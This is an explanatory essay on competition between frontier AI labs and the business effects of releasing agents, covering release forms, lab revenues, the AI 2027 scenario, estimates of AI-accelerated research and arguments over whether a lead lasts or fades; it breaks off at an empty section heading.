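# Competition between frontier AI labs and the business effects of releasing powerful agents

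## Frontier labs, their agents and the ways a model is released

A frontier lab is a company whose best artificial intelligence (AI) model is the most capable available or close to it. In December 2026 three companies clearly qualify: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are a little behind. These companies mostly sold chatbots for the first few years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but they now increasingly sell agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code. An agent can do part of a job that a customer used to pay a person or a software firm to do, so the release of a much stronger one affects businesses that have never trained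 a model as well as rival labs.

A *model* is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and other data to turn an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what it does. Labs measure and price the use of a model in *tokens*, units of text roughly the length of a short word. *Compute* is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, for training and running models. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can pass on part of the stronger model's ability.

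### From chatbot to agent

Suppose an office manager has a folder of twelve regional sales spreadsheets and wants a two-page report with a chart. A chatbot only produces text, so the manager has to open the files, paste in the figures, read the reply and copy the useful parts into a document.

With an agent, the manager grants access to the folder and types one instruction. The software around the model passes on the instruction with a list of tools for listing folders, reading and writing files, and running programs. The model outputs a request to use one of these tools. The software carries out the request and adds the result to a running record, which the model processes before it outputs the next request. The first step lists the folder, and the next few open the spreadsheets. One region has reported in thousands of dollars and the rest in single dollars, so the model writes a short program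 to put them on the same scale. The program fails on a blank row. The software adds the error message to the record, and the model corrects the program and runs it again. In later steps, the model makes a chart, writes a document, saves the file and writes the manager a short note.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for agents, with four tests for inclusion. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level objective, change its surroundings as well as converse, and handle loosely worded instructions across related tasks. In practice, the second test required at least three tool uses without help, and the third required permission to write to a computer. The system in the example passes all four if it can also take on a different job. A chatbot fails the third because it can only converse.

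Labs also have to decide when an agent should stop and ask for permission. OpenAI built its agents, called dots, to ask before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Users can add their own rules.

### The main products so far

The agents that matter most for this subject are recent:

- **February 2025: Claude Code.** Anthropic released its coding agent as a research preview. It plans, writes, tests and debugs software.
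- **May 2025: Codex.** OpenAI launched its own coding agent.
- **January 2026: Claude Cowork.** Anthropic extended the approach to office work, with an agent that reads files and operates applications. Its release pushed down software shares, according to Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026).
- **September 2026: Muse.** Meta offered a personal agent to its existing users, who number in the billions.
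- **29 September 2026: dots.** OpenAI introduced its answer to Muse, at first only for business customers and subscribers to its expensive Pro plans.
- **2 December 2026: dots for $20 a month.** OpenAI opened them to its Plus subscribers worldwide.

*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a claim in Anthropic's prospectus that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. In September 2026 the company began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat product, so that a user can go from a question to a long task in one conversation. Whether the product acts as a chatbot or an agent increasingly depends on what the user asks for.

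Meta went straight to the general public, while OpenAI started with heavy users, mostly developers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). OpenAI did so partly because of cost. Each dot, as its assistant is called, has its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI's head of consumer ChatGPT called the service "compute-heavy" and said that wider access would need a breakthrough in efficiency. The company then began to send tasks to cheaper models when those were good enough. By OpenAI's own measurement, one of these models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A lab can therefore have a strong agent for some time before it can afford to sell it to everyone.

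Many other companies sell agents, but few use their own models. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2025, 13 were tools for automating business processes, and nearly all 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies that build on these models are customers of the frontier labs, and they increasingly compete with the labs' own products.

### How the labs earn money

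Anthropic sells its models in three ways, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Developers and companies can connect their software to Claude through an application programming interface (API) and pay per token, with no minimum. Large customers can sign contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate. Individuals can subscribe for $20 a month, or $100 to $200 a month for higher limits.

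Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimates that business customers bring in roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue. More than 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Office workers who do not write code bring in much less, averaging under $75 a month on Anthropic's enterprise plan.

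Every step in the sales-report example uses tokens, and the growing record goes back through the model each time. A customer who pays by the token therefore pays more for a long agent task than for a short answer. A subscriber on a flat fee may pay nothing extra, in which case the lab bears the cost. Morningstar's analyst expects Anthropic to move from subscriptions towards charging for use.

OpenAI depends more on the general public. It sells subscriptions for $20 to $500 a month and API access to developers, and has added advertising. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models attract users, and revenue from those users helps pay for more compute. This is the company's account of its own strategy, but it explains why labs value a successful release beyond the revenue it brings in that quarter.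 Google and Meta can also pay for AI out of large advertising businesses that existed long before it.

### Users and revenue

OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic. ChatGPT had close to 1 billion weekly users in late July 2026, The Information reported. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% would use Gemini and 5.4% would use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Muse is newer, but its app topped the download charts soon after its release, according to Fried.

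Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in revenue. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $17 billion, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous three months and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Multiplied by four, the third-quarter figure is $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects a recent pace of sales over twelve months, was $50 billion in early October, about $20 billion below earlier reports (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). It was about the same at the end of November (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, since one comes from a securities filing and the other from press reports, but the gap is wide enough to show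 that a lab can have far fewer users and still sell more.

Neither company is comfortably profitable. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it had to buy compute at short notice and high prices. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report that Forlini cites. So far, investors have been willing to pay for Anthropic's growth. Its November share offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The first day's trading briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

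### Forms of release

"Release" covers several quite different acts. They run from a model that never leaves the building to one that anyone can copy.

The most closed form of release is **internal use**. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that Anthropic's models already carry out some of the company's research tasks automatically, and that the company is considering whether to require human approval for some of these tasks. Customers don't see a model that a lab uses only internally, and rivals learn about it from published results, staff who change jobs, and whatever the lab chooses to disclose. Outsiders therefore can't reliably judge a lab's best model by its best public one.

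In a **restricted release**, a lab gives the model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Those organisations can try it on their own work. Everyone else has to rely on the lab's announcements and test scores, and on whatever the selected users say. Rivals still learn that the capability exists, which can be useful to them.

**Paid access** through an API is open to almost any developer or company with a payment method. OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol to developers this way in September, at a fifth of the price of its flagship. Customers can send the model whatever the terms allow, measure the quality, speed and cost of its replies, and build it into products. A rival can also buy access, benchmark the model and collect its outputs. It could then train its own model on those outputs, which is called distillation, though labs' terms commonly forbid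 this. The weights stay on the servers of the lab or a licensed host, so outsiders cannot examine or alter them directly.

A **consumer product** reaches the most people but can show them less of the model. With Dots, for example, a Plus subscriber sees the finished booking or spreadsheet and the requests for permission along the way, but OpenAI decides which model handles which task. A rival can easily copy the features and the price, but it is harder to work out how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

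The most open form of release is **open weights**. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, anyone with suitable hardware could download them, run the model without paying DeepSeek, and adapt it. Competitors could study the model's internal workings as well as its answers, but they did not get the training data. Once people have downloaded the weights, a lab cannot withdraw them as it could an API or a consumer product.

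### Where observers disagree

Labs seem to lose leads in capability quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on Claude models that users disliked and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Deutscher reported that by the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. But Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the quarter when its models were supposedly behind. Perhaps customers stay with a supplier for reasons other than whether it has the best model, or perhaps the whole market was growing fast enough to raise every lab's revenue.

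It is also unclear who earns from a lead. By Anthropic's own figures, price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, and customers kept that money. Much of the money also goes to suppliers of compute. Anthropic had $895.4 billion of spending commitments at the end of September, nearly a third of it to Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and it has a further deal worth more than $100 billion with SpaceX. Google and SpaceX, two of its largest suppliers, own competing labs, so they gain from Anthropic's success even when their own labs lose a sale.

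For businesses outside the AI industry, especially software firms, a stronger agent could be a cheaper component or a substitute for what they sell. It could easily be both, since a company may build its product on Claude and then see Anthropic offer something similar a few months later.

The last dispute is about whether a lab can wait without falling behind its rivals. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Mowshowitz nonetheless takes the original filing to mean that Anthropic will slow its development only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates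 how much Anthropic would give up for safety. A company has reasons to sound competitive in a prospectus, which is written for investors, so the labs' decisions are better evidence on this point than their descriptions of themselves.

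## The case that a strong agent gives its maker a lasting lead

In the argument for a lasting lead, one release eventually puts a company ahead for good. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into a month-by-month story about the near future. The argument has five premises, and each faces a serious objection.

1. A new agent can be far better than anything else on sale. Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026, scored 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, against 24.7% for Fable 5 and 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to R&D World. But these are Anthropic's own figures for a single benchmark. A lab can be far ahead in science and level or behind in office work.

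2. Rivals need months to catch up. *AI 2027* put them three to nine months behind the leader. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario, has since put the lead among the top American labs at zero to two months. A lab's real lead may be longer than the gap between public releases, though. DeepSeek released R1 a month after OpenAI released its o1 model, but the scenario's authors think OpenAI probably had something as good as R1 a few months before that.

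3. Agents speed up AI research, so the leader pulls further ahead. However, rivals have agents too, and they can often buy the leader's.

4. Customers build their work around the agent and stay. A company gives the agent access to files and accounts, writes instructions for it and teaches staff to check its output. But instructions are mostly plain text that a competing agent can also follow, and a software firm that uses a model through an API may be able to replace it without its own customers noticing.

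5. The revenue buys more compute, which makes the next model better. By the count in Todd (2026), *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Todd also points out that competition from open models can push prices well below what the work is worth to customers. And Google and Meta have advertising to fall back on.

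The third premise matters most, because without it a lead of a few months brings only a few months of extra sales and the customers and compute gained from them. The fifth premise is weaker than it was when Todd wrote. Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, but its growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 equals an annual rate of only about 4.6-fold.

### How *AI 2027* pictures releases

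*AI 2027* is a scenario about an invented American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, several competing public models match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's older model, and one of them has open weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which its own researchers are already using. In late 2026, just as the others seem to be catching up again, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1 and easier to adapt to particular uses. It keeps the next model, Agent-2, for itself.

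In July 2027, the other American labs release systems that nearly match what OpenBrain had in January. They also ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has too much support from the President. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, which is ten times cheaper than the full Agent-3 and less capable, but still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

From Agent-2 on, OpenBrain no longer sells its best model. It uses that model for research and releases a smaller one when competitors threaten to catch up. So the lead in this story comes mostly from internal use, and the releases defend OpenBrain's market position.

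In the scenario, companies almost stop hiring new programmers after the July 2027 release, but consultants who help firms adopt AI do better than ever. Investors put billions of dollars into start-ups that build products on top of AI models. Many new apps and business software products appear, and almost every white-collar profession faces several credible start-ups that promise to disrupt it. Many other companies therefore get a chance to earn money from the agent, even though the lab that made it is far ahead.

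### The 2026 entries and what happened

AI 2027 predicted the technology better than the shape of the industry. Its forecast of a much cheaper model in late 2026 was close, since OpenAI's Sol models cost far less than the company's flagships. But in the scenario, OpenBrain's cheaper model, Agent-1-mini, leaves every competitor far behind, and no company managed that. Fable 5.1 topped a widely used index of model quality in September, but by November Google was ahead of Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks.

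*AI 2027* also forecasts that the stock market will rise 30% in 2026, led by OpenBrain, the chip designer Nvidia and the companies that have made the best use of AI assistants. The forecast can't be fully scored until the year ends, but the part about who leads the rise already looks doubtful, because Anthropic's shares started trading on an exchange only in November. Even a 30% rise would be weak evidence for a lasting lead, since the market could also rise because the gains from AI had spread widely.

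Some sceptics now find the scenario more plausible. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied its models in 2025 and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive than it predicted, because of research bottlenecks, the labs' commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, they thought many of the scenario's specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

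### How much AI research AI now does

A lead compounds only if AI does a large part of AI research, and Anthropic has estimated how much Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous, but by August Claude "led" about 26% of it, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised.

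A 26% share does not measure how much faster the research goes. If each piece of work had taken the same time, and the pieces Claude led now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, with nothing else changed. The true figure could be lower, because supervision takes time, or higher, because Claude also worked closely with staff on most of the rest. Anthropic also relied on its own model for the ratings.

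Choosing which experiments to run is harder to automate than writing the code for them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is only as good at choosing experiments in January 2027 as a 25th-percentile scientist at OpenBrain. Anthropic tested a similar skill by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic ran this experiment itself and did not measure how much time a lab saves by relying on Claude's choices.

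METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the speed-up itself. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

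Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the estimate hard to check, but they also suggest that Anthropic thinks its rivals could learn a lot from its methods.

If METR is right, AI research is ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which has the overall rate of progress doubling in March 2027, about five months after METR finished its work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) also puts the speed-up several months ahead of the scenario. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's earlier *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found progress on quantitative measures at only about 65% of the predicted pace.

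Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra's final guess is about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

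Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that only labour speeds up. A lab whose researchers can test ideas faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli finds that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A lead would then depend more on who can pay for research compute, and Google can pay for a lot of it.

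Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the doubling as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.

OpenAI also shows signs of acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's history of pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, while admitting that it shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

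AI doing research is only one possible reason. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary one, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader indices of capability show no such break in trend. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

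The sevenfold figure is therefore poor evidence of how much research AI is doing. If gw is right, it is even evidence against a lasting lead, because OpenAI made up for two slow years within months.

### When a lead grows

A lab's lead grows only if its research is faster than its rival's. METR's estimate mainly compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's research is faster than a rival's.

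Suppose one lab is four months ahead of a rival, and the leader's agents let it do research 1.5 times as fast. Each month the leader does research that would take the rival 1.5 months, so its lead, measured at the rival's pace, grows by half a month. After four months the lead is six months, and after a year it is ten.

Now suppose the rival has the same agents from the start, perhaps because the leader sells them. Both labs add 1.5 a month, so the gap stays at 4. But the rival now needs only 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 months, to cover that gap, so the agents have shortened the leader's head start.

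The rival might also build equivalent agents once it reaches the level at which the leader started, which takes four months. The gap is 6 by then. Both labs then add 1.5 a month, so the rival needs 6 ÷ 1.5, or four, months to reach the level the leader is at by then. The leader is further ahead in capability, but its lead in time is the same.

| What the rival has | Gap after a year, in months of the rival's ordinary research | Time the rival then needs to reach the leader's current level |
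|---|---|---|
| No comparable agents | 10 | 10 months |
| The same agents from the start | 4 | 2.7 months |
| Its own equivalent after four months | 6 | 4 months |

So a leader that gets good agents first lengthens its lead, measured in time, only if it also has an advantage that its rival still lacks on reaching the same level, such as more compute or secret methods. OpenBrain has such an advantage in August 2027, when its Chinese competitor is only two months behind but has half as much compute. AI makes the competitor's research 10 times as fast and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast.

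A lab that sells its best agent earns more money for compute, but it may also lose some of its lead by speeding up its rivals' research. It can limit this risk by selling a weaker agent than the one it uses itself, as OpenBrain does in the example with Agent-3-mini.

A lead could become decisive without getting longer if research gets fast enough. At 25 times the ordinary pace, two months of algorithmic research would produce more than four years' worth of ordinary progress. At the doubled pace METR estimates for Anthropic, a two-month lead is worth about four months of ordinary progress, which a rival could plausibly make up. The case for a lasting lead therefore depends on the speed-up continuing to grow. Cotra thinks this is a reasonable default expectation, while Davidson thinks it could go either way.

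## The case that the lead fades and the gains spread

A lab can have the best agent on sale and still earn little from being ahead. Rivals may release models that are nearly as good, so that most of the profit goes to companies that own the data centres, sales force and other assets needed to run and sell models. Or customers may take so long to reorganise their work that even a much stronger agent changes little for years. Both are reasons to expect less from any single release, but they favour different companies and partly conflict.

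### What customers buy besides the model

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), who works at Italy's central bank, studied two open-weight models from Chinese rivals, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026. Both came close to the best closed models of their day. A closed model is one that customers can use only through its maker's service or a licensed host. Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and the model is only one part of it.

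The office manager's agent, for example, needed software and tools around the model, and a report that quoted last week's prices would also need a search system. Someone has to run the model on enough chips for it to answer quickly, and a company that relies on the agent will want a contract that covers reliability, security and support. A lab that publishes its weights gives away only the model. Economists call the other things a supplier needs in order to earn money from the model *complementary assets*.

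Kimi K3, for example, ranked third on a widely used index of model quality and second to Claude Fable 5 in a test of long office projects. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. The model also produced text at less than half the speed of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Taboga lists five protections for established labs: bundling, switching costs, differentiation, trust and private data. Google has all five, but an independent lab (one without another large business behind it) has some only in part.

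Bundling means selling the model together with the rest of the service. Anthropic has its own software to bundle, Claude Code and Cowork, but it rents its compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic must pay its cloud suppliers much of what it has promised them, however little its customers use.

Anthropic also depends on other companies to reach customers. Cloud marketplaces, the online shops where companies such as Amazon sell software to their cloud customers, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). About 16 cents of every dollar sold this way in 2025 went to Amazon or Google, according to a Reuters calculation reported in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (2026). Both companies invest in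 Anthropic, supply its compute, sell its models and compete with it. They can also see its prices and commercial terms. Anthropic has warned that this could influence how they allocate compute and which models they promote.

Switching costs are the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. The sources Taboga mentions are chat histories, permissions for coding agents, connections to other programs, and prompts and tests written for one model's habits. As evidence that these costs matter, Taboga points out that customers of the model marketplace OpenRouter mostly used closed models in mid-2025, at $1.86 per million tokens, when open models that performed about 90% as well were available at $0.23. But Taboga also says that changing models on such a marketplace is easy, so the premium may be due less to switching costs than to the high value customers place on reliability or the last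 10% of performance.

Analysts disagree about how locked in Anthropic's customers are. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months but describes switching costs as longer-lasting, because customers have built Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes treats this kind of lock-in as something Anthropic still has to achieve.

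Anthropic's contract terms support Rolfes's argument. Much of the company's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. It now offers discounts to those who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Kahn reports that in June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its sales in the second quarter alone. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, though other customers who are free to leave may find switching a nuisance. The head of another company told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

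Independent labs do better on differentiation. Anthropic sells a range of models at different speeds and prices, and some customers prefer the way Claude writes or how much initiative it takes. A rival that matches the flagship model doesn't automatically match the rest. But differentiation is probably the easiest of the five protections to build, for rivals as well.

Trust matters most to banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies, which need documented handling of their data and a supplier they can hold liable. Anthropic and OpenAI have a clear advantage with these customers over Moonshot, which is subject to Chinese laws on cooperation with state intelligence. Their advantage is smaller over an American cloud company that runs Moonshot's weights on its own servers and signs the contract itself. American labs can also have trouble with trust. Mowshowitz mentions "data retention issues"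 with Fable when explaining Anthropic's weak third quarter.

Private data is the least certain protection. Google has its index of the web and YouTube, OpenAI has the largest base of consumer subscribers, and Anthropic has records of how businesses use Claude. Taboga does not settle how much these are worth, since rivals may capture part of that value through distillation.

An independent American lab mostly lacks its own compute, its own route to customers and another source of income, which makes it vulnerable to a price war. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research. If it had charged a quarter less and usage had stayed the same, its revenue would only just have covered those two costs, before paying staff. It could still have served customers at a profit, but it would have struggled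 to pay for the next model. Lower prices would probably have increased usage, but Anthropic would then have needed more compute too.

### Open-source software in the 1990s

Taboga's precedent is open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and use for free. As it spread in the 1990s, companies that sold software feared that they would lose their profits to free substitutes. Three decades later both kinds make money. Taboga gives four reasons, each with a parallel in AI:

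1. **Free code suited only some users.** Firms with their own engineers wanted to inspect and change it. Most others wanted a finished product, with training and someone to call when it failed. Model weights likewise need chips, specialists and monitoring before they are any use.
2. **Sellers moved into the services around the software.** They offered managed databases, security and consulting. Labs are doing much the same when they sell agents instead of bare models.
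3. **Demand grew.** Free web-server software helped to create the commercial internet, which then needed databases and other products that companies sold. In AI, R1's low costs raised fears that labs would need fewer chips, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.
4. **Sellers took up open source themselves.** Microsoft went from hostility towards the free operating system Linux to supporting it on its own cloud. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have all published open-weight models.

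The fourth reason works best for a company that controls something scarce that is used with the free product. Nvidia sells more chips when good models cost nothing, and Google can rent out the computers to run them. If Anthropic released its models for free, it would be giving away most of what it sells. Amazon and Google have a reason to want Anthropic to stay profitable because they own part of it, but they can also earn money from hosting its competitors.

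Taboga says that some software companies did lose, without naming any, but Sun Microsystems is an obvious candidate. Sun sold expensive servers with its own operating system, and lost much of that market to cheap machines running Linux. It had embraced open source and bought the company behind the free database MySQL before Oracle acquired it in 2010. Owning the hardware didn't save Sun because cheaper hardware arrived along with the free software. Taboga thinks something similar could happen to computing capacity in AI if Chinese chipmakers become competitive at scale.

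The comparison has weaknesses. Taboga concedes that companies, not volunteers, made today's open models. These companies paid for expensive training runs and published the results for strategic reasons, so they could also stop. Running a model also costs much more than running most software because every token takes compute, so even freely available weights cost money to use.

Models also age faster. A good web server stayed useful for years, but over 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Some of that revenue comes from customers moving from one Claude model to the next. Still, the figure suggests that a free copy of last year's model would take little of a frontier lab's current business, as long as the lab can keep paying for new models.

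If Taboga is right, the gains from a strong agent may not spread very widely. Customers get lower prices, but much of the profit moves from one group of large companies to another. Investors seem to have seen Kimi K3 this way, since the shares of two specialised Chinese labs fell much further than those of Alibaba and Tencent, which have other businesses.

### Why organisations hold back the effects

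None of this explains how quickly a stronger agent changes the companies that buy it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of change in society depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They build on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Both transformed the world, but Narayanan and Kapoor still call them "normal" technologies.

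Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but a new drug still needs clinical trials, which take years. They want to know whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. The consultant Mark Neely applies the same thinking to companies in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026). Neely names approval chains, procurement rules and risk frameworks as the usual constraints, and thinks some of them exist for good reasons while others are just habit.

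Suppose a bank takes twelve months to launch a new type of loan, with four months for writing the software and eight for legal review, testing and approvals. An agent that writes software ten times as fast would cut the total to 8.4 months. A later agent that writes it instantly would save only another 0.4 months, or about twelve days, while halving the time for review, testing and approvals would save four months. The bank therefore benefits substantially from the first good agent but gains little from the next one until it changes its approval process.

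Kapoor and colleagues agree on many points with people who expect rapid progress. They call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, expect very capable models to remain widely available, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they doubt that success on tasks with easily checked answers will carry over to open-ended work.

Some evidence supports this doubt. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use. The researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model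 use unspent. The full paper on the experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), reports that the agents did complete all the engineering without human help.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. The experiment also predates Fable 5.1 and the other models of autumn 2026. Still, its result is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, because that estimate covers well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress. They don't expect that progress to lead to an explosion, since speeding up some parts of research even a hundredfold does little if the other parts take most of the time.

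Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which is harder to reconcile with slow change. Some customers can evidently adopt agents very fast. But a company can buy an agent in an afternoon and give it to staff who otherwise work as they did before. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is about what happens after that, so it could be right about productivity and jobs even while the labs' revenue grows rapidly.

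### Where the two arguments conflict

Established software firms benefit when their customers are slow to change. A hospital that needs two years to approve a new system won't replace its patient records software with an agent this spring, however good the agent is. The firm that sells the records software can use that time to build its own agent, perhaps on top of Claude or GPT.

But the same rules make a lab harder to replace once a customer has approved its model. If the hospital eventually approves Claude, it will need another long review before it can switch to something cheaper. So the slower organisations are to approve new tools, the less we should expect a lab to lose its customers when rivals match its model. A brief lead could even be worth years of revenue if it comes when many large customers are choosing a supplier.

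How much this helps a lab depends on which customers it has. A start-up that adopts an agent within a week can usually drop it just as quickly, as Lindy's move to DeepSeek suggests. Hospitals and banks take longer both to adopt an agent and to leave it, so the first revenue after a release is probably the least secure. Labs also can't wait for slow customers as comfortably as software firms can. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and customers who take two years to decide don't help it pay for compute this year.

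### Whether agents make switching cheaper

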